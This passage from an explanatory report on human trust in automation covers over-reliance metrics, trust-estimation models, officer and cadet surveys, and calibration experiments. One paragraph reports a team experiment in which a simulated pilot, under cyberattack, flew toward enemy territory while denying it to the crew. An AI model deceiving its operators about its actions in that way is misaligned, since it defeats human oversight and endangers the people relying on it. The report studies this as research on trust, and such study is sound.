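Weighting mistakes by their seriousness can change the ranking. Suppose all 100 pieces of advice are recommendations to fire, and firing wrongly is four times as bad as wrongly holding fire. If each wrongful shot counts for 4 penalty points and each missed target for 1, A's 20 wrongful shots total 80 points. C's 16 wrongful shots and 16 missed targets also total 80 (64 + 16), while B's total is only 40. Reporting over-reliance and under-reliance separately lets a commander choose weights that suit the mission.

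These rates still don't show why people acted as they did. B may have spotted the errors, or may distrust the system in bad weather, when it happens to be wrong more often. Operators may also sometimes accept advice without relying on it, because they would have reached the same answer alone. If there is time, testers can check for this by recording the operator's own judgment before showing the advice.

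To calculate the rates, testers also need to know which advice was wrong and to have enough examples of wrong advice. Estimating over-reliance to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 examples. If the system errs once in 1,000 cases, testers would have to watch about 100,000 cases. They can plant errors to speed this up, but an operator who sees many errors in a test may become more suspicious than one who sees almost none in service.

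### Estimating trust from events

Some researchers try to build models that calculate a person's trust from what the system has just done. If such a model worked, it could track an operator's trust using few questions and no sensors.

The Beta model, a simple example, keeps running totals of good evidence, *a*, and bad evidence, *b*, and estimates trust as *a*/(*a* + *b*). The starting values of *a* and *b* represent the person's first impression. In this version, each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 4 to *b*, because failures often affect trust more than successes do.

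| | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After five successes | 13 | 2 | 0.87 |
| After one failure | 13 | 6 | 0.68 |
| After 26 more successes | 39 | 6 | 0.87 |

One failure lowers trust by more than five successes raised it, and trust takes 26 successes to recover. If a failure added only 1 to *b*, recovery would take seven successes.

The model describes how trust might change, which can differ from how it should change. Suppose this person keeps working with a system that is right 80% of the time. In every 100 cases, the 80 successes add 80 to *a* and the 20 failures add 80 to *b*, so the estimate drifts toward 0.5. The person would end up undertrusting the system no matter how much experience they had.

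The model also treats all failures alike and assumes that the person notices them. A Patriot operator who never learned that a label was wrong would have had no reason to trust the software less. The weight of 4 is an assumption, and researchers need to replace it with values measured in people.

#### A test with 51 people

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, fitted a different model to the reports of 51 people. While doing subtraction problems, participants supervised a group of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 km across. They could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors better.

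Schaefer's 14-item form supplied each person's starting level of trust. During the search, people reported whether their trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and each reported change moved the estimate by 5 percentage points. If someone reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused until they did. The pauses prevent the missing answers that were a problem in the CAE study, but a real mission can't be paused to collect reports.

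The model predicts trust one step ahead:

next trust = *A* × current trust + *B* × performance + *G*

Performance compares the robots' recent rate of finding survivors with their average since the start, and is positive when the recent rate is higher. *A* determines how much of the current trust carries over, *B* determines how strongly trust responds to performance, and *G* is a constant. The model uses one set of values when the recent rate is at or above the average and another when it is below, because people may lose trust faster than they gain it. When trust is near 0% or 100%, the model adjusts the values to keep trust within those limits.

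Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each person's first full session and tested it on the second. They compared a separate model for each person, a single model for everyone, and a model for each of three groups whose members' trust changed in similar ways. About 59% of people were "ambivalent," meaning their trust rose and fell at similar rates. Another 33% were "pessimistic," quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8% were "optimistic," with the reverse pattern.

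All three group models had smaller maximum prediction errors than the model for everybody. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, these errors were also smaller than those of the individual models. Williams and colleagues think the individual models fitted the quirks of a single session too closely.

This suggests that an average operator may be a poor guide to many real ones, but it is weaker evidence that three is the right number of groups. Eight percent of 51 people is about four, and the largest error among four people tends to be smaller than the largest among 51, even if the model is no better. In the equations for the pessimistic group, better recent performance also goes with slightly lower trust. Those people may have been reacting to something the performance measure missed.

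The study did not test whether a model could place a new operator in the right group and then predict that person's trust. Any such prediction would also have the same weaknesses as the self-reports used to build the model.

Williams and colleagues hope the robots will eventually use the estimate to guide a supervisor's trust to an appropriate level. To do that, the robots would also need a good estimate of their own trustworthiness. If they adjusted their behavior only to win back lost trust, they could create overtrust just after a failure.

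### Measuring the trust of commanders and users

Most of these measures are designed for people at the controls. A commander who sends a battery to defend a base, or a pilot who flies over the battery, may never accept or reject a label. Their gaze and heart rate would also reveal little about their trust in a system they aren't watching.

Questionnaires can reach commanders, and there is some evidence that people can answer sensibly without using a system. The 2025 tests of the Jian scale relied on written descriptions. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* first tested its questions on people who watched videos of automated cars, and their scores differed between a near failure and uneventful trips. A commander who reads a test report also judges a system without using it.

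Not every TOAST item suits commanders who have never used the system. They can judge the statement "I understand the system's limitations," but they can't say much about being "rarely surprised" by its responses. Malle and Ullman's 16-item Multidimensional Measure of Trust is promising for commanders because it covers moral trust as well as performance. However, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), the paper presenting the measure did not report a test of validity.

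The studies behind these scales don't show that a score predicts whether a commander will send a system on the right missions, or whether a pilot will take the right precautions near one. *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (2024) says that researchers have given little thought to how well trust measures perform in operational environments. The US Army has begun developing a survey for soldiers who use AI weapons. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) says this is partly because the existing scales were validated mainly on civilians and inexperienced soldiers. Opinion surveys reach more officers, but the questions are usually about imaginary systems.

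Testers could instead measure commanders' decisions. They might describe 20 missions, 12 inside a system's operating envelope and 8 outside it, and ask which the commander would approve. A commander who approved 11 suitable missions and 1 unsuitable one would have much better resolution than one who approved 7 suitable and 5 unsuitable missions, although both approved 12. This applies the over-reliance and under-reliance rates to the choice a commander actually makes.

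The exercise works only when the missions have a right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that measures of calibration suit well-defined problems but that researchers often apply them to other kinds. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI program for directions as a storm approaches. The program correctly identifies the shorter path, so the hiker is right to trust its answer. But the hiker may have asked the wrong question, because that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips and is hurt.

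A commander can make the same kind of mistake. Testers can check whether a battery works in heavy rain, and so whether the commander was right to trust it in those conditions, but they can't score in the same way whether defending that base was worth the risk to friendly aircraft. Calibration still matters, because a commander who is wrong about the battery's limits will weigh that risk badly.

A pilot's behavior can be a misleading measure of trust. Nathan White was worried about the Patriot batteries, but an observer who counted his flights over them might have concluded that he trusted them.

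Researchers would do better to ask pilots how likely a battery is to mistake their aircraft for a threat, first with a working transponder and then with a failed one, and to compare the answers with test results. A pilot who gave the same low figure for both would be in danger whenever the transponder failed. Researchers could also ask whether pilots expect the crew to catch such a mistake. The comparison is possible only if the military has measured those error rates and is willing to share them with its pilots.

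## Surveys of officers, soldiers and drivers

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College. His survey provides some of the most detailed evidence on what US officers say they would want from a system before trusting it. Most respondents were between 36 and 55, and the military draws its future generals and admirals from such officers.

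### What changes senior officers' trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers to imagine the US Army adopting a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a "peer adversary." Each officer read nine versions of the scenario and rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5. The survey software randomly varied nine features: the technology's platform, purpose, precision and autonomy; the civilians killed and friendly troops saved; the contribution to the mission; the regulation; and which other countries used the technology.

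This method, called a conjoint experiment, estimates how much each feature matters compared with the others. Asking officers directly whether human oversight matters wouldn't show this, since nearly all might say yes. When the features vary at random, the very precise systems and the less precise ones are alike on average in every other way, so any difference in their average ratings estimates how much precision affects trust.

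Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral:

| Feature | Version in the scenario | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate | 0.59 |
| | Substantial | 0.62 |
| | Maximum | 0.70 |
| Autonomy | Control shared by person and machine | 0.68 |
| | Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Civilians killed | Highest number | 0.47 |
| Friendly troops saved | Lowest number | 0.58 |
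| Contribution to the mission | High | 0.67 |
| Regulation | By the United States | 0.66 |
| | International | 0.67 |

Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, or a little under half a point on the original scale. The difference between moderate and substantial precision was small enough to be chance. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with the highest number lowering trust by 0.31 compared with a system that killed at most two civilians. This suggests that the officers were thinking about total harm, as commanders need to. But they knew from the scenario how many people had died, and a real commander has to decide before knowing that.

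The officers trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or manual operation. Full autonomy lowered trust further when the purpose was to strike targets. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. That request mixes two different measures, precision and accuracy. The imaginary aircraft identifier would pass a 95% accuracy test in the field but fall far short of 95% precision.

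Either kind of regulation earned more trust than none. The platform and the other countries using the technology made little difference.

*Trust but Verify*, an earlier Modern War Institute article by Lushenko on the same experiment, reports that nearly 100 officers took part. They were a convenience sample, chosen for availability rather than to represent the military. Their roughly 800 ratings are enough to detect large effects, but can't show what most US officers think. The earlier article presents the results as about trust on the battlefield, while the 2026 article presents them as about strategic decisions. The battlefield description fits the scenario better, because the scenario concerns a technology that troops use rather than advice to national leaders.

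### Support without trust

Officers may be willing to adopt a system they don't trust. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a separate experiment with five groups of officers at the same two colleges. Four groups read about AI that made either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth group's scenario didn't specify the type of decision or oversight.

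Compared with officers in the fifth group, who were told less about the system, officers trusted strategic AI 18.8% less under machine oversight and 10.5% less under human oversight.

Officers expressed more support for tactical AI under machine oversight than trust in it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare they would not have chosen. A commander with too few troops may also have good reason to use a system they distrust, because they may have no better option. A commander's decision to use a system is therefore weak evidence that they trust it.

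Officers who feared that the United States would fall behind in an AI arms race also trusted the technology more, yet use by China or Russia had no clear effect in the conjoint experiment. These results may be compatible, because the first is a correlation between two attitudes, and officers who like new technology may hold both. The experiment varied the scenario at random, so it is better evidence of whether news about a rival would change an officer's trust.

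### Future officers

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the conjoint experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept lower accuracy, especially from a system that contributed a lot to the mission. A commander might therefore underestimate how much error crews would tolerate.

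The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) with Lushenko, warns senior officers against assuming that younger people share their attitudes. But he doesn't think officers should simply defer to the young. In the podcast discussion *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Lushenko and Henschke, he points out that people can be used to a technology without understanding it well.

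Galliott and Wyatt surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019 (*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2020). They described four levels of autonomy and asked whether the trainees would be willing to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission."

About 94% of trainees were willing or somewhat willing to deploy with the robot if a person controlled every function, and 87% if it could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself. Willingness fell to 52% if the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about using force within set areas, and 23% were unsure. Galliott and Wyatt write that most trainees would not deploy with a robot at the highest level, which could use force independently, but their figures for the army, navy and air force imply that about 47% were unwilling.

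The sharpest fall therefore came when the robot was given some control over the use of force, not when it first acted on its own. The wording may have contributed, since 27 trainees were reluctant to deploy even with a robot under complete human control, although Australian forces already used remote-controlled gun turrets.

The trainees also rated how much various benefits of autonomous systems influenced their views. Between 83% and 89% rated reducing harm to Australian troops, allies and civilians as important, while only 26.5% said the same of lower costs. Fewer than 12% gave much weight to reducing harm to enemy fighters, which is a concern if these future commanders are expected to ask whether a robot can recognize surrender.

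### What cadets say and what they do

People who report the same level of trust can respond very differently to a machine's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. On a 0-to-1 index of trust in AI, the cadets scored 0.61 and the public group 0.59.

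The two groups differed more on particular questions. Members of the public who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. The cadets were more worried about AI's dangers but also more convinced of its benefits.

Participants then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They could change their answer after receiving advice, which could be wrong, from either an AI program or a human analyst. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, a cadet had an estimated 8% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18% for a member of the public. The trust index did not reflect this difference.

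The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still being tested. Testing made almost no difference to how often the public changed theirs. It is sensible to consider a developer's evidence, but the cadets knew nothing about what the tests had covered.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better judgment, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. Guessing would score about 50%. The difference in how often the two groups followed wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, age and sex. However, the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar.

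#### Did they reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected the AI's correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed its wrong advice. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the number of trials makes this doubtful. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so they can have removed almost none of the trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed.

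If those trials are still included, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice. The 45% figure would greatly exaggerate people's aversion to algorithms. Even if those trials are excluded, someone may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI, as Kahn and colleagues note.

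Another study, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, found strong aversion to algorithmic advice, especially when many civilians might be harmed. Adding explanations reduced this aversion. But more caution in those cases may be correct, because the more harm a wrongful strike would do, the more likely a recommendation must be to be right before firing is justified. If a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target, that probability must be at least 95%, so an operator could reject a recommendation that is 90% likely to be right without undertrusting the software.

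### Soldiers who depend on aircraft they don't fly

In 2017 Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald published a survey of US troops who coordinate air support from the ground, including the controllers who direct aircraft during attacks. According to Modern War Institute's summary, these troops preferred crewed aircraft to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Schneider and Macdonald called this the "warm fuzzy" problem.

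Ground controllers can describe a target and request a strike, but they depend on someone else to fly the aircraft. The drones that US forces used for such strikes also had human pilots, working remotely, so the survey measured trust in a distant crew as well as in a machine. Controllers may have felt that a pilot overhead would understand their situation better or share some of their danger. That could reassure them even if the pilot's weapons were no more likely to hit the right target.

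Drone operators, among others, disputed the findings. One objection is that troops were gaining experience with drones, so a survey taken at one time might reflect familiarity rather than a lasting judgment. A controller who had worked with jets for years and drones only twice could reasonably prefer a jet in an emergency. Researchers could test this by comparing controllers with different amounts of drone experience, or by surveying the same controllers again after more missions.

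### Drivers who use partial automation

In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, published a survey of about 600 regular users of three systems that help with steering and speed. All three require the driver to keep watching the road. Even so, 53% of users of General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 42% of users of Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

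This is widespread overtrust in the first two systems among people who are both operators and users. The large differences between the systems suggest that experience with automation doesn't fully explain the overtrust. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, which might make it seem more capable than it is. The systems' advertising and the kinds of people who buy each car could matter too. The survey left out people who had tried a system and stopped using it, so it probably missed many of those who trusted it least.

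### Do rank, experience and danger matter?

The senior officers and student cadets took part in the same experiment a month apart, so their answers are the best comparison by rank. But the officers were also older and had served much longer, so the results can't show whether cadets will become more demanding, or whether promotion or seeing equipment fail would be the cause.

Experience doesn't seem to have one consistent effect on trust. The West Point cadets knew more about AI than the public and followed less of its bad advice, while many regular users of driving automation trusted it too much. These results are compatible because using a system and learning its limits are different kinds of experience. A driver whose car has steered well for a year may not have seen any of the situations in which it fails.

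The effect of danger is harder to assess. Ground controllers wanted a pilot in the aircraft when troops were under fire, and Australian trainees became reluctant when they imagined deploying beside a robot that could decide to use force. But officers at the war colleges, who rated a technology from a safe distance, also wanted a person involved. To isolate the effect of danger, researchers could ask the same officers whether they would send an air-defense battery on a mission and whether they would fly over it. Officers who would send the battery but not fly over it would be accepting a risk for others that they would refuse for themselves.

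None of these surveys asked developers and operators the same question. The flight tests by Wang and colleagues came closer, since engineers and pilots assessed the same flights, but only five people took part. A larger survey could give both groups the identifier's test results and the share of aircraft in the field that are hostile, then ask how many of its next 100 alarms would be real. The correct answer is about nine, and the survey would show which group was more likely to answer 99, the figure from the tests.

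### How quickly opinions change

Turunen and Keinonen, in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025. Among other things, they asked whether the officers could rely directly on a picture of the battlefield put together by an AI system. Many said they could if the system had been thoroughly tested, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Some thought AI would make fewer mistakes than a single person, though many wanted a human to interpret the result.

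Another question was whether militaries should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Answers changed markedly in autumn 2025, when most responses favored using AI as widely as possible. The officers argued that limits would only give adversaries an advantage. Officers could make this argument without believing that AI works, so the change may reflect support for AI more than trust in it. It may also partly reflect differences between the officers who took the course in different years.

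Lushenko surveyed officers in October 2023, more than two years before US forces used Maven throughout the war in Iran. Some of those officers may since have worked with software like the technology they were asked to imagine, and could now answer quite differently. People who already use real systems, such as the 114 soldiers in another survey, can at least base their answers on having seen those systems succeed or fail.

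## Controlled experiments on bringing trust into line with performance

In an experiment, researchers can make a system fail and observe how people respond, which they can't do by surveying officers about their opinions. They have compared several ways of helping people trust a machine when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. These include showing the machine's confidence level or the reasons for its output, explaining its mistakes, and prompting people who seem to rely on it too much.

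Most participants have been students or online volunteers acting as operators. The best sign that a method works is better resolution, meaning people accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. A method that makes people accept more of both has raised their trust without helping them spot errors.

### Showing the system's confidence

A confidence display shows, as the system runs, an estimate of how likely each recommendation is to be correct. Suppose that 20 of a system's 100 recommendations are wrong and the display marks 40 as doubtful. If 17 of the 20 errors are among those 40, an operator can catch them by checking only the doubtful cases. If the system's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, checking the 40 doubtful cases will catch about eight errors.

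McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display of a decision aid's changing confidence on 30 instructor pilots. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence updated continually. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

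Matching trust to performance is harder with language models because a single answer can contain many claims. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 online volunteers eight hard medical questions, each with a language model's answer. Four of the answers were wrong. One group saw no estimate of the model's uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or shading on each word that was darker where the model was less certain. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

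| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score per answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| One score per step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

The shading raised people's agreement with the model by about six percentage points whether the model was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

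The step-by-step scores didn't change agreement, but people who saw them checked less. They clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and they also searched the web less. They may have felt that reading the scores was itself a check, although the scores came from the same model as the answer.

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect the model's overconfidence was part of the reason. They chose not to select answers with good uncertainty estimates because they wanted to test what people see in practice. The three displays also differed in appearance and in how the model's uncertainty was calculated, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of finer detail.

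Confidence displays helped trained pilots using one aid but did not help volunteers using another. Before adding such a display to an air-defense console, testers should check whether the software is right more often when it reports high confidence, because some programs, like the one in the Air Force's targeting experiment, report high confidence when they are wrong.

### Showing plans, reasons and predictions

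An operator can also judge a recommendation by looking at what produced it. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes a US Army Research Laboratory model of "agent transparency" with three levels of information: the system's current and planned actions, the reasons for them, and their predicted outcomes. If software proposes sending a patrol boat to investigate a suspicious vessel, the first level would show the boat and its route. The second might give the reason for choosing that boat, such as its being the closest, and the third might give its predicted arrival time and chance of success.

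Mercado and colleagues tested the model with a simulated base defended by air, ground and sea vehicles. In each of 24 scenarios, participants chose between two plans, one of which the software ranked higher. Alerts supported the higher-ranked plan in 63% of scenarios, so someone who always agreed with the software would have been wrong in the other 37%.

Participants who saw the software's reasons accepted bad plans less often and good plans more often, which is an improvement in resolution. Adding predictions and their uncertainty also raised participants' reported trust. The extra information didn't slow them down or increase their workload.

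A second experiment tested the effect of showing uncertainty separately from that of showing predictions. Showing uncertainty improved participants' decisions, especially when they needed to reject the software's plan. It didn't significantly raise reported trust, so the benefit would not have been visible from trust scores alone.

The results were less encouraging with a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad. Showing the robot's reasons raised trust in one experiment and showing its predictions raised trust in another, but showing its uncertainty added no benefit in either. Barnes and colleagues say researchers still need to work out which tasks and displays benefit from including uncertainty.

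More explanation can also hurt performance. In simulated convoy missions, an operator supervised several vehicles and watched for threats while software suggested route changes. Short written reasons reduced overreliance on the software, but superfluous information made performance worse. An air-defense crew might benefit from a short note that a "hostile" label is based mainly on a missing transponder reply. A full account of the classification would probably be more useful in a review after the shift.

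### Explaining why the system makes mistakes

People often expect automation to be close to perfect, so an obvious mistake can damage their trust more than it should. Explaining why mistakes happen might prevent this. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies that tested this idea with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Participants looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army base, and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer.

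The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable versions, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted.

An explanation of this kind can serve as an excuse for the software's errors. An operator who learns that "the software sometimes has trouble with unusual aircraft" may stop worrying about those errors without getting any better at finding them. Knowing that the software tends to mistake steeply descending jets for missiles would be more useful, because the operator could then doubt the missile label and trust the others. To test an explanation, researchers should compare how much operators rely on the software in the cases the explanation covers and in the cases it doesn't.

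In some later research, participants received reasons for individual decisions rather than for errors in general. Barnes and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a simulated robot explained its choices in text messages. Early results suggested that people who understood the basis of a decision were less likely to misuse the robot and less likely to ignore a low-ability robot when it was right. The 2003 result may therefore not apply to every explanation.

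### Identifying the faulty machine

An operator who supervises several machines also has to know which ones to doubt. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an Air Force-funded experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones. Software labeled vehicles in the drones' photographs as friendly or enemy, and the students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. The labels were always correct for some students, while for the others one drone's labels were correct only 70% of the time.

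Some of the students learned each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every response. Students without this information gave all four drones similar trust ratings, even when one was making frequent mistakes. Those who had it trusted the faulty drone much less than the others.

However, informed students with one faulty drone trusted their three perfect drones less, and checked them more often, than informed students whose drones were all perfect. This finding comes from *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023), which gives fuller results from the experiment.

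Shaw treats this "system-wide trust" as an error, which it was in the experiment, because the students knew that the other three drones were always right. In service it might be sensible. If four batteries run the same software and one classifies an airliner as a missile, the crews of the other three have good reason to worry. They have much less reason if the cause was a damaged antenna on that one battery. After a failure, crews therefore need to know which parts the machines share as well as which machine failed.

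de Visser and colleagues also report that combining feedback with practice scenarios produced the best pattern of checking. The students' feedback, though, depended on someone knowing the right answer straight away, which an operator identifying aircraft in a war often won't.

### Prompting people who rely on the machine too much

A constant display is easy to ignore. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested a prompt that appeared only when a person's behavior suggested overtrust. Online volunteers flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint they could use automatic inspection or examine a photograph themselves.

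The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm began and the inspection's reliability fell to 50%. People inspecting by hand were right about 86% of the time during the storm. An on-screen indicator always showed the automatic inspection's current reliability.

Okamura and Yamada inferred overtrust from participants' choices. Someone relies on the machine too much if they choose it when they are more likely to get an inspection right by hand, and too little if they work by hand when the machine is more likely to get it right. A prompt appeared when a participant chose the machine during the storm after doing the same at either of the previous two checkpoints.

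Of the 194 people who joined, 78 flew off course and didn't inspect enough checkpoints in time. The other 116 had one of four prompts or none:

| Prompt | Inspected by hand in the storm | Correct inspections in the storm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 37% | 62% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 63% | 72% |

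Without a prompt, people hardly changed their behavior when the weather changed, even though they could hear the thunder and see the reliability indicator drop. The written sentence worked best, perhaps because it referred to the choice people were making. Those who saw it were significantly better at distinguishing damaged road from sound road than those who had no prompt, although the differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

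Expertise and practice may explain why a constant display helped in the pilot experiment but not in this one. The pilots were experts who flew 28 approaches, while the volunteers had only a few minutes to learn what the indicator meant for their choices. Okamura and Yamada think people might have responded to it in a longer experiment.

The improvement came almost entirely from people switching to manual inspection. Someone who inspects by hand 63% of the time with 86% accuracy, and otherwise uses a machine that is right half the time, should be right about 73% of the time (0.63 × 86% + 0.37 × 50%). The observed accuracy was 72%. The prompt didn't help anyone judge which of the machine's individual results were wrong.

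The message "This choice might not be a good idea" may not have taught participants much about the machine, since someone can obey it without understanding why. The experiment also ended before the weather improved, so it couldn't show whether people would go back to the automatic inspection. Advice that tells people what to do is also risky when it is wrong. In another simulator experiment, with 27 pilots, inaccurate information about ice was especially harmful when the display gave commands.

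The prompt was always well timed because the researchers controlled the weather and knew that people would do better than the machine in the storm. An air-defense battery's software would have to estimate both *M* and *A* during an engagement. If it wrongly estimated that it was more reliable than the operator, it could prompt the operator to stop questioning a wrong label.

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) describes a later method that predicts how a confidence cue would affect a person's reliance before deciding whether to show it. This could reduce the workload of constantly watching a display, but the method still requires a good estimate of how much the person should rely on the machine.

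### Repairing trust after a failure

Having a machine apologize, explain or promise to do better after it fails is a good idea only if people now trust it too little. De Visser and colleagues distinguish "repair," which raises trust that has fallen too low, from "dampening," which lowers expectations that are too high.

Failure doesn't always reduce reliance. In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, people followed a robot's directions during an evacuation even though it had just made mistakes. In early research with unmanned vehicles, de Visser and colleagues found that people's trust in a robot grew with experience even though it made many errors. In either case, an apology could have made matters worse by encouraging people who already trusted the robot too much.

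Trust fell in an experiment that McNeese, Demir and colleagues report in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. In each of 22 teams, two students worked with a pilot presented as artificial to photograph targets with a simulated drone. The pilot was actually a trained experimenter using a restricted vocabulary. Over ten missions of up to 40 minutes each, the teams faced faulty displays, misunderstandings by the pilot and, in the final mission, a cyberattack.

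Participants answered questions about trust after the fourth and tenth missions. Between the two, trust in the pilot fell in high-, medium- and low-performing teams, and it was lowest in the low-performing ones. McNeese and colleagues present this as a loss of trust over time, but the timing of the second questionnaire suggests a more specific cause. In the ten minutes before it, the cyberattack made the pilot fly toward enemy territory while denying it. Anyone who noticed had good reason to trust the pilot less, and an apology that restored their trust would have helped the attacker.

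McNeese and colleagues also summarize research in which humanlike features led people to expect fewer perfect results from automation and made trust more likely to recover after a failure. Lower expectations may be useful, but humanlike features don't show that anyone has fixed the fault. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* notes that people are unlikely to cooperate if the expected benefits don't outweigh the added risks; an apology alone doesn't change the benefits or the risks.

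Trust can also rise without a gain in performance. In one of Shaw's experiments, 60 people played a game in which they defended ships from missiles with a human or an autonomous partner. Describing the partner as a teammate instead of a tool raised their reported trust but not their scores. In a second experiment with another 60 people, some set goals and agreed on roles with the partner beforehand, while others played an unrelated cooperative game. Those who had set goals and roles reported more trust and scored higher, perhaps because they knew who was supposed to do what.

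#### Enough trust for the task

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) argue that researchers have focused too much on repairing trust. The trust a team needs changes during a mission, even if nothing has gone wrong. A firefighter might trust a robot enough to let it search an empty building but not enough to let it decide whether to keep searching or help a civilian escape. Webb and Hunt suggest aiming for "satisficing" trust, or enough trust for the task at hand.

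When a team doesn't trust a system enough, it can try to raise that trust or reduce how much it needs, for example by having a person take over part of the system's job. An air-defense commander who doubts the software in crowded airspace could switch from automatic to semi-automatic mode. Reducing the need for trust is often more honest than trying to persuade the crew that the software is better than it seems, but it only works if the crew has time to do the extra work.

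A crew that greatly overtrusts its software has enough trust, but that trust is poorly calibrated. Webb and Hunt's framework therefore also allows for reducing trust when a robot is poorly suited to the task. They propose measuring trust throughout a mission and adjusting the robot's behavior in response, and have studied whether people and robots moving in step could be a signal of trust. Most parts of the framework have not yet been tested together.

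### When more is at stake

People may check a machine more when they have more to lose, even if their opinion of it hasn't changed. Shaw tested this with 30 participants who each began with $50. They used four simulated drones to keep enemies out of a no-fly zone, while an automated partner used another four to protect a neighboring area. Participants who fell short of a target score lost $10 in one group and $40 in the other.

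Participants who could lose $40 intervened more often in the partner's area and let fewer enemies through overall, but didn't score significantly higher. Shaw concludes that high stakes may lead operators to rely on automation too little and take on unnecessary work.

The scoring rules make it possible to work out when intervention was worthwhile. If the partner destroyed one of the more valuable enemies in its own area, the participant gained 50 points. A participant who stepped in and destroyed it gained only 30, and an enemy that got through cost 30. Let *p* be the chance that the partner would succeed. Leaving the enemy to the partner was the better choice when

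50*p* − 30(1 − *p*) > 30

which simplifies to *p* > 0.75. This assumes that the participant was certain to succeed and had nothing else to do. A participant whose own area was busy should have relied on the partner even at a lower *p*, because an intervention might have let another enemy through.

The size of the possible loss didn't change those points, so some of the extra interventions may well have been mistakes. In air defense, by contrast, higher stakes can justify extra checking, because firing requires stronger evidence when a wrongful shot would do more harm.

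### Does knowing more about AI help?

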